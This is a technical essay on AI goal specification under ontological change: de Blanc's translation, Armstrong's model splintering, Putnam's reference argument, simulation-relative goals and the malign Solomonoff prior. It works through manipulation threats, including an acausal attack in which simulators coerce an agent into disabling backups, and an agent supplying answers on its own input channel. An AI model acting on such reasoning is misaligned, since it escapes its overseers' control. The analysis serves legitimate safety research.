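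De Blanc's criterion therefore selects the match by appearance, and U∘φ gives a silent run a utility of 0. If P is in the third week of a silent calculation, an agent with this utility function and a restart command has a reason to interrupt P and start a process that produces output.

A better sensor helps only a little. Suppose both models also include a power meter, again wrong 1% of the time, which distinguishes the two kinds of running from "off" and "suspended". The match by appearance now scores 8.1 and the intended match still scores 7.8, where lower is better. A silent run looks like "running" on the meter and like "off" on the output sensor, so it fits both old states equally badly. The intended match scores better because it divides the four states into two pairs, which are easier to translate back than a group of three and a single state, not because it tracks whether P is running.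 The agent also needs the meter from the start, since the method requires both models to have the same sensor symbols.

The agent could instead take the match from the evidence that led it to the new model. Physicists who adopted special relativity also learned how to convert the old velocities into the new ones, so they didn't have to search for a match. The agent may have discovered silent runs because a server it had classed as "off" delivered a finished result, which suggests that the old label was wrong. But it may have discovered suspended processes in a similar way, when one resumed, and the designer may want to treat the two cases differently.

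The theorem on natural latents (variables that meet both the mediation and redundancy conditions) also applies to an old model and a new one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use it to choose concepts that future theories will preserve. One kind of natural latent is the part of a system's state that almost certainly stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. Whether P's process exists could be such a part over an hour, while most of its working memory changes.

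This guarantee covers only predictions on which the two models agree, but an agent usually changes its model because some of the old predictions were wrong. It would also preserve a badly chosen concept. If "running" really meant "producing output" in the old model, it would mean the same in the new one, and a program that ran without producing output would still score 0.

### An agent that cannot leave its first ontology

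De Blanc's agent replaces one ontology with another, but some agents can't, because every hypothesis they consider belongs to the same ontology. For example, an agent whose goal is to produce diamond might consider only worlds made of classical atoms. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms in diamonds, and a fixed rule maps arrangements of atoms to readings from its camera.

When this agent sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest atomic world that fits the evidence may contain an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world around that computer and ignore the diamonds in the simulation, which are the ones its designer calls real. It would behave exactly as if it believed in quantum physics but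 was indifferent to everything that happens in a quantum world.

An agent responsible for P could fail in the same way if, in all its models, each process runs on a single machine. If the company starts to spread P over three data centres, the agent might explain what it sees by positing one hidden machine that simulates all three, and then try to protect a process on that machine.

This case is the basis of an objection to de Blanc. If an agent's prior and utility function use the same ontology, the agent never abandons that ontology. It either gets more and more confused or models the new evidence in terms of the old ontology. Its utility function still applies to every hypothesis, so no ontological crisis arises.

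The objection is right about the agent, but it doesn't help the designer, whose goal is no longer connected to real diamonds or to P. The designer may even be worse off, because an undefined utility function would at least give the agent a reason to stop. AIXI would give no signal either, because it would move from programs that reproduce classical predictions to programs that reproduce quantum ones by ordinary updating.

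De Blanc's plan for practical use partly avoids the crisis. The programmer would describe a family of possible ontologies, define the utility function on one of them, and have it translated into all the others before the agent starts. The agent then always has a complete utility function, as long as the family contains an adequate model. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids translating between physical ontologies by defining value on computations, but the designer still has to choose the computations.

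### Rebinding as a choice of values

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would readily decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and go on counting diamonds. Redefining the terms of a utility function in this way is called utility rebinding. There is no known general formula for it that reliably gives the commonsense answer.

Even common sense doesn't always settle how to carry a goal over. Carbon-14 has six protons, like all carbon, but two more neutrons than the ordinary kind. It forms the same bonds, so it can make diamond. It is also heavier and radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The original goal was defined by a count of carbon atoms, with no mention of neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether a carbon-14 diamond counts. Given the same physics, someone who wants diamonds for cutting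 tools could accept it, but someone who wants them to last for a million years could not.

Suspended and silent runs are similar cases for P. The agent can know exactly what the processor is doing and still not know whether the designer would count it as running, since the designer wrote the goal when "running" and "producing output" seemed to go together. A stochastic φ hides the fact that the designer hasn't decided whether such runs count. If φ maps a suspended process to "running" with a probability of 0.4, the process gets a utility of 0.4, as if a coin toss would later reveal the answer.

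A designer can add general preferences about how to extend a utility function, but these are also choices of values. Suppose the old model divides a corridor into ten positions worth 0 to 9, and the new model divides each of them into ten. If φ maps each new position to the old one that contains it, the last ten positions are all worth 9, so an agent that was supposed to go as far as possible could stop at the first of them. A preference for smooth utility functions would fix this by raising the utility by 0.1 at each new position. The same preference could do harm in the goal about P by giving partial credit to a process that is nearly running.

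*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems can cause such changes themselves. Its example is helpfulness, which it argues becomes a different concept once AI-generated misinformation is common. It distinguishes this from distributional shift, in which familiar kinds of cases appear in new proportions and retraining on new data can in principle correct the problem. Similarly, an agent that protects P could invent a way to run half of P's steps in advance and store the results, creating a case that its designer never considered. The paper concludes that any fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting, which seems too strong for the simplest goals. An agent that only has to keep a file identical, bit for bit, can keep comparing bits however the world changes.

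### Model splintering

In *Generalised models*, Armstrong treats ontological crises as part of a wider problem he calls model splintering, in which a concept or goal that is clear in one imperfect model becomes ambiguous in the next. He studies the step from one such model to another rather than how the goal would look in a perfect model, since neither people nor AI systems have one.

In his formalism, a model has a set of features, a set of environments in which it is valid, and a probability distribution connecting the features. A refinement of the model covers at least the same environments and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law, which treats all gases alike. They account for the volume of the molecules, so "a litre of gas" splits into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on.

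Let *R* be a reward function on the old model, and let *q* take each environment in the refined model back to its old description. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R** on the refined model that satisfies

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

for every refined environment *e** that has an old description. De Blanc looks for one best translation, whereas Armstrong expects several refactorings that agree on the old cases. The refinement splinters the reward if natural refactorings disagree about the new ones.

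Suppose that throughout the agent's training, P's process was alive exactly when output appeared. Rewarding a live process and rewarding output are then both natural refactorings of the original reward, but they give different results when the process runs without producing output. Not every new feature causes splintering. For example, learning that some servers have blue cases doesn't make the goal any less clear.

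This approach depends on which refactorings count as "natural." Someone can always construct a refactoring that rewards live processes except on one particular server, or only until next Tuesday. If these counted, any new object would leave every reward with conflicting refactorings. Armstrong therefore requires refactorings to be simple, but he leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate.

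He also shows that an agent can overlook splintering by changing its model in small steps. Suppose the agent's model at first contains only output. When the agent moves from its training environment to the wider world, the natural extension is to reward output. When it later adds process states to its model, the natural extension is still the same. Neither step looks ambiguous, but if the agent had gone straight from the training cases to the final model, it would have seen that those cases fit rewarding a live process just as well as rewarding output. Armstrong concludes that an agent should always compare its current model with the one from training, not just with the previous version.

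In practice, this theory is mainly useful for deciding when an agent should be careful. The agent can go ahead with a plan that scores well under every natural refactoring, such as repairing a fan in P's server. It should ask, or choose a cautious action, if a plan scores well under some refactorings and badly under others, as restarting a silent run does. Armstrong also considers penalising any environment that was improbable in training. He thinks this is almost certainly too restrictive on its own, because even the date will soon be outside the range the agent has seen.

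An agent won't notice every case of splintering. In most neural networks, learning changes only the numerical parameters, not the official set of features, so there is no particular moment when a new ontology arrives. Ambiguity can also appear without any change in the model. If a classifier has been trained only on black cats and white dogs, its training data don't settle whether it should sort by colour or by species, and the problem appears as soon as it has to classify a white cat.

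In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an agent built on these ideas, called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). CoinRun is a platform game in which the coin is always at the far end of the level during training. An agent can therefore learn to run to the end instead of fetching the coin, and it fails when the coin is somewhere else. They report that ACE solves this problem without new reward information in the new levels.

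This is encouraging evidence that an agent can extend an ambiguous goal in the way its designers intended. But the coin and the end of the level are both familiar things in one simple game, so the test doesn't show that an agent can translate a goal into a new ontology. Without new information about the reward, the agent's design also has to favour one reading over the other, and a design that favours the coin may not help with silent runs.

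### Asking the programmers

If the agent knows that its goal has become ambiguous, it could ask its programmers. But it would first have to find them, and the change of model may have affected the definition of a programmer too. An agent whose goal describes programmers as beings made of carbon atoms won't find any in a model that contains only quantum fields.

The same difficulty can arise without new physics. Suppose the agent identifies its programmer as whoever uses the account "admin". It then learns that two engineers share this account with a script that answers "yes" to every question, so the agent's old definition fits all three.

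A description by causes may work better here than it does for most objects. The designer could define the programmers as the people who caused the agent's code to exist. This definition still includes everyone who wrote a software library in the code and the managers who approved the project, but it excludes the script and doesn't depend on what people are made of. The designer could also give up on identifying people and count whatever arrives on a certain input channel as the answer. Like a goal defined on percepts, this definition still works after any ontological crisis, but anyone who controls the input, including the agent, can supply the answer.

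The agent could also contact the programmers while it still uses its old model, and ask how to recognise them in the new one. This works only if the old model is still good enough to find them. It also carries the same risk as small steps, because a series of confirmations, each reasonable on its own, could lead the agent to the wrong people.

Even the right programmers may not have an answer. Armstrong distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't fully expressed from preferences that are themselves undefined. Further questions help in the first case, such as when an engineer has always assumed that a silent run counts but hasn't said so. But if the engineers have never considered whether P survives a week's suspension, and disagree once they do, the agent can't learn the answer by asking what they originally meant. They have to make a new decision, and the agent needs some way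 to act until they do.

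## How the model refers to the real world

Suppose the programmers agree that the symbol RUNS in the agent's model is the right one for "P is running". RUNS is still only a pattern in the agent's memory. Something has to make it refer to what one particular machine is doing, rather than to some other fact that fits the rest of the model equally well.

### A permutation of three machines

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, argued that sentences can't do this, however many of them the model contains.

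A room contains a red, a green and a blue machine. Only the red machine runs P. The red and blue machines are hot, and the red machine sends its backups to the green one. The agent's model has three predicates and a name for each machine. The right-hand column of the table shifts every meaning by one machine, from red to green, green to blue and blue to red.

| Symbol | Intended meaning | Reassigned meaning |
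|---|---|---|
| A | The red machine | The green machine |
| B | The green machine | The blue machine |
| C | The blue machine | The red machine |
| RUNS | Applies to red | Applies to green |
| HOT | Applies to red and blue | Applies to green and red |
| SENDS BACKUPS TO | Relates red to green | Relates green to blue |

The sentence "A RUNS" is true under the intended meanings, because A is the red machine and RUNS applies to it. It is also true under the reassigned meanings, because A is now the green machine and RUNS now applies to that machine. Under both sets of meanings, "B is HOT" is false and "everything that RUNS is HOT" is true.

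The same holds for every sentence in the model. Let *I* give the intended meanings and let π be the permutation. For any name *a* and predicate *F*,

$$I(a) \in I(F) \iff \pi(I(a)) \in \pi(I(F))$$

Each simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value, and so does any sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "every". There are five such reassignments for three machines and 3,628,799 for ten.

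Under the reassigned meanings, RUNS stands for being the next machine along from one that runs P. The property is odd, but the green machine does have it. The trick resembles the labelling under which a rock runs any program, except that it relabels the agent's model instead of the rock.

Observations don't rule out the permutation either. Suppose the red machine lights a lamp that the agent can see. We can permute only the machines and let the word for the lamp still refer to the lamp. "A LIGHTS the lamp" stays true if LIGHTS now relates the green machine to the lamp.

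Putnam's main mathematical tool was the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, which he used to argue that the axioms of set theory don't determine what "set" means. He then extended the argument to all of science. Some critics have attacked the mathematics, but Button largely defends it in *The Metamathematics of Putnam's Model-Theoretic Arguments*. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) thinks the theorem is hardly needed, because any world with enough objects can supply a copy of any model.

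As PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains, Putnam meant the absurd conclusion that "cat" might really mean dogs to count against metaphysical realism, the view that even a theory that passes every possible test could be false. He proposed that understanding a language means knowing how to check its sentences. On that view, nothing further is needed to connect words to objects, and we don't intend the interpretation in which "cat" means dogs.

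This remedy would not suit the designer of an agent that protects P. If "P is running" means roughly that the accepted checks come out positive, a forgery that passed them all would make the sentence true. The designer needs the sort of realism that Putnam rejected, in which P can have stopped even though every check indicates that it is running.

### Causes and eligible properties

Khlentzos (2025) points out in *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* that a realist must therefore explain what makes one interpretation the intended one. Many philosophers look for the explanation in causes. In one version, which Putnam attributes to Gareth Evans, a term refers to the dominant source of the beliefs that contain it. The term A would then stand for the red machine because that machine produces the readings that the agent stores under A.

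Putnam mentions a small difficulty with this. The dominant source of our beliefs about electrons may be textbooks rather than electrons. An agent could similarly have learned most of what it knows about P from a manual. Evans answers by restricting the kinds of causal chain that count. Putnam's main objection is that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". If the designer adds the sentence "A refers to whatever causes the readings under A", the word "causes" is as open to reassignment as LIGHTS was.

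Lewis replies that this objection confuses a condition with a description of it. The causal theorist requires the interpretation to respect actual causes, not just to make the sentence about causes true. Lewis concedes that the sceptic can't lose the debate, because the sceptic can question the words of every answer, but an answer can be correct even if it doesn't settle the debate.

Lewis prefers a different condition, which he takes from G. H. Merrill. Properties that mark real similarities between things are more eligible to be the meanings of words. For a physicalist such as Lewis, mass and charge are the most eligible. Other properties are less eligible the longer the chain of definitions needed to reach them from the basic ones. The correct interpretation best balances giving words eligible meanings against making sentences true. In the three-machine example, "runs P" has a shorter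 definition than "is next along from a machine that runs P", so it is the better candidate for RUNS.

Eligibility, much like a limit on complicated labellings, excludes bizarre meanings but not close competitors. For example, "sends a regular heartbeat" is probably easier to define in physical terms than "runs P", and the two may coincide in everything the agent has seen. Lewis accepts that moderate indeterminacy will remain.

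Eligibility also doesn't help when the machines are alike. Suppose all three run P and are equally hot, and each sends its backups to the next one in a ring. The permutation then changes only the names and leaves every predicate the same. The difference matters to an agent that has to protect the original process, but not to one that just has to keep at least one copy running.

### What a cable can fix

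A designer can partly settle what the model's symbols refer to through the agent's physical connections. When the model's output is to repair A, the agent sends a signal down a wire that leads to the red machine, regardless of what anyone thinks A means. Reassigning the symbols on paper doesn't change what the agent does. An engineer who moved the wire to the green machine would change the effect of the agent's actions without changing its model. This is a good enough answer to the permutation argument for engineering purposes, whatever its merits as philosophy.

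But the wire leads to a machine, not to P, the program the goal is about. If operators move P to the green machine, the wire still ends at the red one. To follow P, the agent also needs a description of it, which can match something other than P.

The designer therefore has to combine the two, for example by defining P as the program whose process sent certain readings through this wire on a certain day. Lewis recommends a similar mixture for ordinary words. He thinks descriptions, many of them about causes, do much to fix reference, and that eligibility rules out perverse ways of satisfying them.

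### If the server is simulated

Whatever the wire connects to might be part of a simulation. Lewis discusses a brain that has always lived in a vat, connected to a computer. If reference depends on causes, the brain's word "Vienna" refers to the part of the computer's program that produces the brain's thoughts about Vienna, so the brain may be right when it thinks "I am in Vienna". Lewis warns that this argument rules out only certain errors, and that the brain could still be badly deceived in other ways.

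An agent trained in a simulated data centre is in a similar position, because its symbol RUNS stands for something that simulated servers do. If engineers later connect the agent to a physical data centre, the symbol has two sets of causes, one simulated and one physical, and for a while it may be unclear which set the symbol stands for.

Chalmers argues in his book *Reality+* (2022) that things in a simulation are real. If we have always lived in one, there are still tables and servers around us, and we were only wrong about what they are ultimately made of. This is easier to accept for programs than for tables, since a computer that simulates every step of P thereby runs P. But the designer can agree that a simulated server is real and still want P to run somewhere else. At least three goals are possible:

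- P runs in the outermost world, the one that nobody simulates.
- P runs in the world the agent is in causal contact with, meaning the one that affects its inputs and responds to its actions.
- P runs in as many possible worlds as it can, with more weight on some worlds than on others.

The table shows where they differ.

| Case | Outermost world | World in contact with the agent | Every possible world |
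|---|---|---|---|
| P and the agent are in the same simulation | Counts only if a run inside a simulation is enough | Counts | Counts, with some weight |
| P runs in the outermost world, but beyond the reach of any signal | Counts | Does not count | Counts, with some weight |
| P runs only in a possible world that is not actual | Does not count | Does not count | Counts, with some weight |
| The simulators pause everything for a week | P has a gap of a week | No gap by any clock the agent can read | Depends on whose steps the goal counts |

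For a goal about the outermost world, the designer must also decide whether P counts as running when its server is simulated, because the host computer that simulates the server is also running P. Suppose the designer requires a server that isn't simulated, and the agent gives probability 0.2 to being in a simulation. Protecting the server raises P's chance of lasting from 0.70 to 0.95. The agent values this gain of 0.25 only if the server isn't simulated, so the gain is worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Protecting the server would still be the better choice even if the probability of a simulation were 0.99. The agent therefore behaves as if it were not in a simulation, unless it finds some way to influence the world outside.

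The goal about causal contact is closer to what most designers would mean by "this server", but its boundary isn't sharp. If the agent is simulated, the host computer also affects its inputs, so the designer has to specify that the goal concerns the nearest thing in the causal chain that fits the description of P's server.

### Valuing P in every possible world

Kosoy developed a goal of the broadest kind in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, before her work on infra-Bayesian physicalism. She represents each possible universe as an infinite sequence *x* of 0s and 1s, and weights the sequences by the Solomonoff prior μ, which favours those that short programs produce. The agent maximises

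$$E[U] = \int U(x)\, d\mu(x)$$

The weights don't change when the agent observes something. Kosoy uses updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had any evidence.

Her example is an agent in the Game of Life whose goal is for gliders to exist. To define this goal for any universe, she fixes a code that turns every possible history of the grid, lawful or not, into a sequence of bits. The utility is higher if many cells in the decoded history obey the game's rules and those cells contain many gliders. Choosing a different code changes the weights only by a limited factor. A designer could treat P the same way, by rewarding each sequence according to how much of it decodes to P following its own rules.

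This goal removes the question of whether P runs "in the world". A simulated run counts, but if it takes ten more bits to locate than an ordinary run, it has about a thousandth of the weight. A commenter objects that most of the difficulty may now be in writing the code, which would have to recognise gliders wherever physics produces them, including in a computer that runs the Game of Life as software. This is the same problem as finding P inside an unfamiliar model.

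Deadlines also stop working. If a sequence is possible, so is the same sequence with its beginning cut off, so an event that comes late in the full sequence comes early in a shortened one. Kosoy notes that an agent whose utility function gives little weight to the distant future would therefore still care about it a lot. Similarly, an agent with the goal that P run until T, counted from the start of each sequence, would have reasons to care about P long after T.

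Another commenter doubts that simplicity should determine how much we care, because in a universe that lasts forever, a moment whose date has a short description would matter more than its neighbours. Kosoy answers that without a penalty for places that are hard to locate, Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random fluctuations, would dominate the total. This explains why some penalty is necessary, but not why it should be this particular one.

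*Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) takes a more radical position on simulations. It asks what an agent should expect to observe next instead of what is true of the world, and concludes that shutting down a simulation does not generally end its inhabitants. That would matter to an agent that defines survival by its own inputs, but not to an agent whose goal is about a server, because the process on that server has still stopped.

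### Bridge rules and simple simulations

An agent with a simplicity prior may come to believe that it is in a simulation without seeing any sign of one, because the prior favors hypotheses with short bridge rules. A program that computes the history of a universe also needs a bridge rule to pick out the agent's camera and read its pixels, and every extra bit in that rule halves the hypothesis's prior probability.

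Paul Christiano argued that distant reasoners could exploit this, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* expands on his argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some universes with very simple laws produce intelligent life, which may go on to control enormous computing power.
2. Some of these civilisations want to influence other universes. They work out that agents elsewhere use a simplicity prior to make important decisions.
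3. They simulate such an agent's surroundings and generate the inputs it would receive.
4. "This simple universe, read at the place where the simulators put the inputs" is now one of the hypotheses in the agent's prior. If its description is short enough, the agent finds it more probable than the truth.
5. The simulators keep the inputs accurate until an important decision, and change what follows so as to reward or punish the agent's choice.

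Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because nothing travels between the universes. The agent is influenced only by its own beliefs about what simulators would do. In her version, the simulators deliberately make the bridge rule short, perhaps by storing the inputs where a very short program can find them. The agent becomes almost certain that it is in the simulation, and the simulators use this to make it take an irreversible step in their favour.

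Whether the attack works depends on a count of bits. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a version by Wei Dai, in which both universes have the same laws *L* but different starting conditions, *I*₁ for the agent's own universe and *I*₂ for the simulators'. If *K* is the length of the shortest description, the two hypotheses cost

$$K(L) + K(I_1 \mid L) + K(\text{pointer to the agent's planet})$$

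$$K(L) + K(I_2 \mid L) + K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

Dai argues that these totals are about equal. If the simulators run a trillion simulations, and civilisations like theirs are a common outcome, the simulations together far outweigh the original.

The simulator hypothesis may also need fewer bits for the pointer. The simulators want to influence only agents that make decisions, so their choice of target already excludes stars and dust clouds, while the ordinary hypothesis needs extra bits to exclude them. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose this saves 200 bits. If the simulators' universe takes 150 more bits to describe than ours, their hypothesis is 50 bits shorter overall, which makes it about 10¹⁵ times as probable. If it takes 250 more bits, their hypothesis is less probable by the same factor.

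For an agent that protects P, the attack would be a threat. Suppose the agent believes that simulators want it to switch off a backup system. In an ordinary world, obeying lowers P's chance of lasting from 0.95 to 0.60. In the simulation, P's chance of lasting is 0.95 if the agent obeys and 0.05 if it refuses. If the agent's goal is about whichever world it interacts with, it obeys once it thinks the probability of being in the simulation is above 0.28. An agent that cares only about unsimulated servers would ignore the threat, although simulators could still tempt it by offering to run P on their own hardware.

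### Objections to the argument

One natural response is that the prior has made no mistake, because an agent that is probably in a simulation should take that into account. *Changing my mind* presents this as an earlier view and partly retracts it. Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction based on this prior, has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer. It gives the same low probability to reading a robot's camera as to reading a dust cloud. The probability for the camera should be higher, and this error gives the simulators their advantage.

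*Changing my mind* also lists what the simulators need. Their universe must be simple and must produce intelligent life fairly early, because specifying a very late date takes more bits. They must care a lot about other universes, and may have to coordinate with rival simulators. The agent's own universe must be computable and preferably simple, or the simulators would have to run far more simulations to include it. The agent must also be able to reason about the simulators, at least roughly.

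Each important moment that passes without interference is also evidence against the hypothesis that the simulators interfere at such moments. Moments with short descriptions run out as well, since fewer than 1,024 can be described in under ten bits. Dai replies that the simulators can abandon a simulation after interfering and start again from an untouched one, which maintains the combined weight of the hypotheses. But each hypothesis then has to specify when the interference happens, which takes more bits.

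According to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the attack requires a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. A commenter there considers such gaps ordinary, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

Real agents have limited computing power, so a designer could exclude every hypothesis that takes too long to run. This would remove most simulated civilisations, but also any full simulation of our own universe. The remaining hypotheses would be efficient predictors, and a critic of this proposal worries that some of them might have goals of their own.

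Some readers have also suggested that the agent could refuse to give in to simulators, which would remove their reason to simulate it. But the agent sees the threat only as an ordinary prediction that most of its options will end badly. To refuse, it has to recognise which of its beliefs come from simulators, and it can only do that by using the same prior that produced those beliefs.

*Changing my mind* concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw but that the prior probably isn't malign in practice. That seems reasonable, given how many quantities in the argument are unknown. It is also unclear whether the problem applies to the approximations a real agent would use.

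Infra-Bayesian physicalism is partly an attempt to remove this vulnerability, since its hypotheses don't include a bridge rule to the agent's inputs. Kosoy and Appel point out that the goal can reintroduce a bridge rule. If the designer defines "P is running" in a fixed ontology and adds a rule that translates physical states into it, simulators could arrange their own universe so that the shortest such rule takes its output from whatever they have written there. This is one of Kosoy and Appel's reasons for defining goals on the programs a universe runs instead of on its physical states.

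## Why some uncertainty always remains

Even if the designer has found P in the agent's model and decided which world the goal is about, the agent may be unsure whether P will run until T. Its uncertainty can be of three kinds:

- Factual uncertainty is about what the world is like, such as whether the power supply is failing.
- Logical uncertainty is about the results of computations. An agent can have P's complete code and its next input and still not know whether P will crash, because it hasn't worked through the steps.
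- Semantic uncertainty is about what the goal's words cover, such as whether P counts as running during a suspension.

If P has sent no output since Tuesday, the server may have lost power, P may be in the middle of a calculation that may never finish, or an operator may have suspended it. The power light shows whether the server has power, and running the calculation on a faster computer might show whether it finishes, but no instrument can show whether P still counts as running while it is suspended.

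Standard probability theory deals only with uncertainty about facts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an ideal Bayesian agent knows every consequence of its beliefs, so it has no logical uncertainty. Wolpert (2017) gives an odd example in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. If someone truthfully tells an agent the product of two huge primes, many formal theories of knowledge imply that the agent already knows the primes, because the product determines them.

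### Hypotheses that predict the same inputs

Bayes' rule has a simple form for the odds between two hypotheses, given evidence *e*:

$$\frac{\Pr(H_1 \mid e)}{\Pr(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{\Pr(H_1)}{\Pr(H_2)} \times \frac{\Pr(e \mid H_1)}{\Pr(e \mid H_2)}$$

Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the status page is truthful, and H₂ the hypothesis that someone has stopped P and forged the page so well that every possible input has the same probability as under H₁. The ratio of these probabilities is always 1, so if the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of H₁, they are still 99 to 1 after a million observations. The observations can only make both hypotheses more or less probable relative to others, such as a clumsy forgery.

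This argument assumes that every action the agent could take would have the same results under both hypotheses. An action with different results would help the agent tell them apart. For example, a new power meter might give a normal reading with probability 0.9 if P is running and 0.3 if it isn't, so one normal reading would raise the odds to 297 to 1. But that reading wouldn't count against a hypothesis in which the forger controls the meter too. All the agent can do is give such a hypothesis a low prior probability, perhaps because an elaborate forgery takes many bits to describe. This doesn't always help, because simulation hypotheses may be short. The original bridge transform leaves a similar doubt, because an agent that uses it can never rule out that the universe runs a given program.

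A famous theorem by Ray Solomonoff may seem to promise more. Let *M* be the universal predictor, which averages the predictions of all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to simpler ones. Let μ be the true probability distribution of the agent's inputs, which the theorem assumes is computable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the bound as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{x_{1:t}} \mu(x_{<t}) \big(M(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

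Here *x* with index <*t* stands for the inputs before step *t*, *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, and O(1) is a constant. The left side is the total expected squared error of all the predictions the agent will ever make. If *K*(μ) is 1,000 and each input is one bit, this total is at most about 693, ignoring the constant. Each step at which *M*'s probabilities are wrong by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so the agent should expect at most about 35,000 such steps, however long it runs.

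The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur, and they never quite reach zero. Suppose the status page has shown "running" *n* times in a row. *M* then assigns a change at the next step a probability of roughly 2 to the power of minus *K*(*n*), where *K*(*n*) is the length of the shortest description of *n*. Round numbers have short descriptions, so *M* assigns a higher probability to a change after 1,000,000 observations than after 982,093, though both probabilities are very small.

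Errors can also add up when only some of the inputs follow a rule, for instance if every status bit appears twice among other data. The errors on the predictable bits tend to zero, but *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) proves that for some computable patterns the sum of these errors is unbounded, although the sum of their squares is bounded.

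A stronger theorem in the *Treatise* covers the agent's whole future:

$$\sup_{A} \left|M(A \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(A \mid x_{<t})\right| \longrightarrow 0 \quad \text{with } \mu\text{-probability } 1$$

*A* can be any event defined by the sequence of inputs, such as "the page never shows 'stopped' again". But "P is running" is not such an event, because H₁ and H₂ differ on whether P is running yet give every sequence of inputs the same probability. If one of them is true, an agent that considers only these two predicts the page perfectly from the first step, but its odds on whether P is running stay at 99 to 1.

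### An agent smaller than its world

Solomonoff's bound also assumes that μ is one of the hypotheses that *M* averages. Demski and Garrabrant call this assumption realizability. An embedded agent can't rely on it, because a model that covered the world in every detail would have to include the agent in every detail, so the agent's model of itself would be as big as the agent.

Without realizability, the agent still has one guarantee. Its predictions can be only a limited amount worse than those of any hypothesis it considers, and the limit depends on that hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If a hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,024, the agent's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most 10 bits, even over a trillion predictions. But Demski and Garrabrant note that even with this guarantee, the agent's beliefs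 can oscillate forever, its probabilities can be badly calibrated, and it can be wrong about hidden variables and about what causes what.

An invented example shows how this could affect P. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses: the power supply is sound and triggers a warning on 40% of days, or it is failing and triggers one on 60%. In fact the supply is sound, but a loose wire triggers warnings at random on half of all days. Each warning multiplies the agent's odds that the supply is failing by 1.5, and each quiet day divides them by 1.5. If the agent starts with even odds, it will be more than 99% sure that the supply is failing whenever warnings outnumber quiet days by at least 12, and more than 99% sure that the supply is sound whenever quiet days lead by at least 12. With probability 1, the agent will reach each of these conclusions infinitely often. Its beliefs would settle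 if it also considered a loose wire, but someone would have to think of including that hypothesis.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that a larger agent would still be limited. In their setting, the agent's capacity depends on the size of its internal state, so for any finite size, some sequences of inputs and outputs exceed that capacity. We can see why by counting. An agent with *m* bits of memory has 2 to the power of *m* internal states, but there are twice as many sequences of *m* + 1 input bits. At least two of these sequences must leave the agent in the same state, and from then on it can't tell which one it received, even if only one contained a warning about P.

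A small agent may still hold the right hypothesis if the world has a short description. Demski and Garrabrant allow that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions but only be able to work out the consequences roughly. Its uncertainty would then be logical rather than factual. The agent may also not need a complete model. To protect P, it can ignore the plumbing of the building next door, which is safe unless the pipes run above the server.

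Real agents also only approximate the ideal predictor. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much error this can add. They assume that, on data drawn from the ideal predictor's own mixture of environments, a learned predictor's expected total loss is at most η bits above the ideal. In an environment with prior weight *w*, the extra squared error is then at most a constant times η/*w*, and they prove that this bound is tight. Averaged over environments by prior weight, the extra error is only of order η.

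The construction behind this result starts with an event to which the ideal predictor gives one chance in a billion, such as a particular forgery. A learned predictor could toss a coin for each of the next million predictions after that event and still be at most 0.001 bits worse overall, because the event hardly ever occurs in training. A predictor can therefore have excellent average results and still make useless predictions about a rare threat to P. Training on more examples of the rare case would help, but the designer would need to know which case to add. If the weight *w* of that case rose from one in a billion to one in a thousand and η stayed at 0.001, η/*w* would fall from a million to 1.

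### Irreversible mistakes

Even an agent with the right hypotheses may have no safe way to find out which is true. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates this with two environments. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* even once leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, *a* and *b* are swapped. No learning algorithm is guaranteed to avoid the trap in both.

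Suppose an agent trying to keep P running must send one of two unlabelled commands each day. One extends P's lease on the server, and the other erases P and all its backups. The agent learns which is which after one attempt, but if it chose wrongly, P is already gone. If it tosses a coin to make the first choice, it loses P half the time, whichever command is the one that erases P.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions: the agent must act, it can't observe anything beforehand that distinguishes the two cases, and the mistake is permanent. Much of reinforcement learning theory drops the last assumption. Some results apply only to environments without traps, where no mistake is permanent. Others apply only if the environment restarts after each episode, or if performance in each episode is scored without counting the damage from earlier ones. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed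 for such episodes eventually enter every trap they encounter.

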